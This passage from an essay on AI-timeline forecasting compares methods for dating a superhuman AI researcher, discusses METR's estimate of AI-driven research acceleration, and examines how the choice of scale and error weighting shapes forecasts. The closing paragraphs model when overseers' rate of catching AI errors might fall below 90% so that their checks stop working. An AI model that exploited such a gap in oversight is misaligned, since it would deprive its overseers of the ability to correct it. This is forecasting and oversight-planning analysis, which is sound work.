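Lifland and colleagues adjust the raw survey figures used here because they suspect that employees overestimate their own uplift. They also correct for an unusually strong model near the end of the period. These adjustments are sensible, but the table shows why a forecast shouldn't rest on such a short and steep trend. The dates differ by three years because uplift still had to increase fivefold, whereas ForecastBench's AI models had only a small gap left to close.

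Their model gave similar dates whether they used time horizons, uplift or AI companies' revenue. They took this as a somewhat encouraging sign, which it is, but the three versions share most of the model's other assumptions, so all three could be wrong in the same way.

### When the trend itself changes

Three months later, new evidence about the pace of progress moved the forecasts much further than any change of unit had. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

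They then tried several ways to forecast a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human ones and no AI:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the staff's reported speed-up exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
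| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates span more than a year, but the scale explains only part of the spread, because the methods also use different data and only the full model includes further acceleration from automation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) makes the same point more starkly, noting that if the acceleration compounds, extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year.

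In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR measured only the automation of AI research. Becoming superhuman at everything else may require data that AI companies can't collect quickly, so faster AI research wouldn't necessarily bring that milestone forward by the same amount. If so, one line can't represent both milestones, whatever its units. I put more weight on this objection than on any disagreement about standard deviations.

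Earlier trends were also curved, even on a logarithmic scale. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that METR's time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but was doubling about every 135 days in 2025. Ten doublings would take almost six years at the historical rate and less than four at the 2025 rate.

Ho and colleagues built the Epoch Capabilities Index without assuming that performance depends in any particular way on computing power or task length. Even so, Epoch AI found that the leading score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Choosing a different scale could not have helped forecasters predict that change in how companies train AI.

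### Choosing a scale

Forecasters often choose the scale on which past progress looks most like a straight line. That is a start, but any steady rise is straight on some scale. For example, if we scored each level of performance by the year in which AI first reached it, progress would be exactly one point a year. The forecast would be useless, because nobody would know the score for parity until AI reached it. A fairer test is to choose the scale using older data and check it against newer data. Elo passes that test in chess from 2006 to 2020, with an error of 55 points.

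The forecast date also depends on the size of the errors, because ordinary line-fitting treats every measurement as equally precise. If ratings are uncertain by 30 points everywhere, the strength ratio is uncertain by about 0.02 when the AI system is 400 points behind and by nearly 2 when it is 400 points ahead. A line fitted to the ratios would therefore depend almost entirely on the latest and noisiest results. Elo ratings also vary in precision if testers play only 100 games per system. The standard error is about 35 points for an even match, 60 for a 400-point gap and 175 when the weaker side's expected score is only 1%. Forecasters can correct for this by giving less weight to lopsided matches.

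The share of errors that overseers catch is probably the best quantity to track for oversight, because a limit on it means the same thing to everybody. If 90% is the lowest acceptable rate, and experiments show that overseers catch 90% of errors at a certain gap, that gap becomes the limit. Researchers can then state that limit in any unit without changing which systems pass.

The forecast date would still depend on the scale. Suppose overseers catch 98% of errors at the start of 2025 and 96% at the start of 2026. If the detection rate falls by two percentage points every year, it reaches 90% at the start of 2029. If the share of missed errors doubles every year instead, the detection rate reaches 90% in spring 2027. Both assumptions fit the two measurements. They predict 94% and 92% for the start of 2027, so a test then could begin to distinguish them if it included several thousand errors.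 With only 100 errors, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, and overseers could still be planning for 2029 a few months before detection fell to 90% and their checks stopped working.
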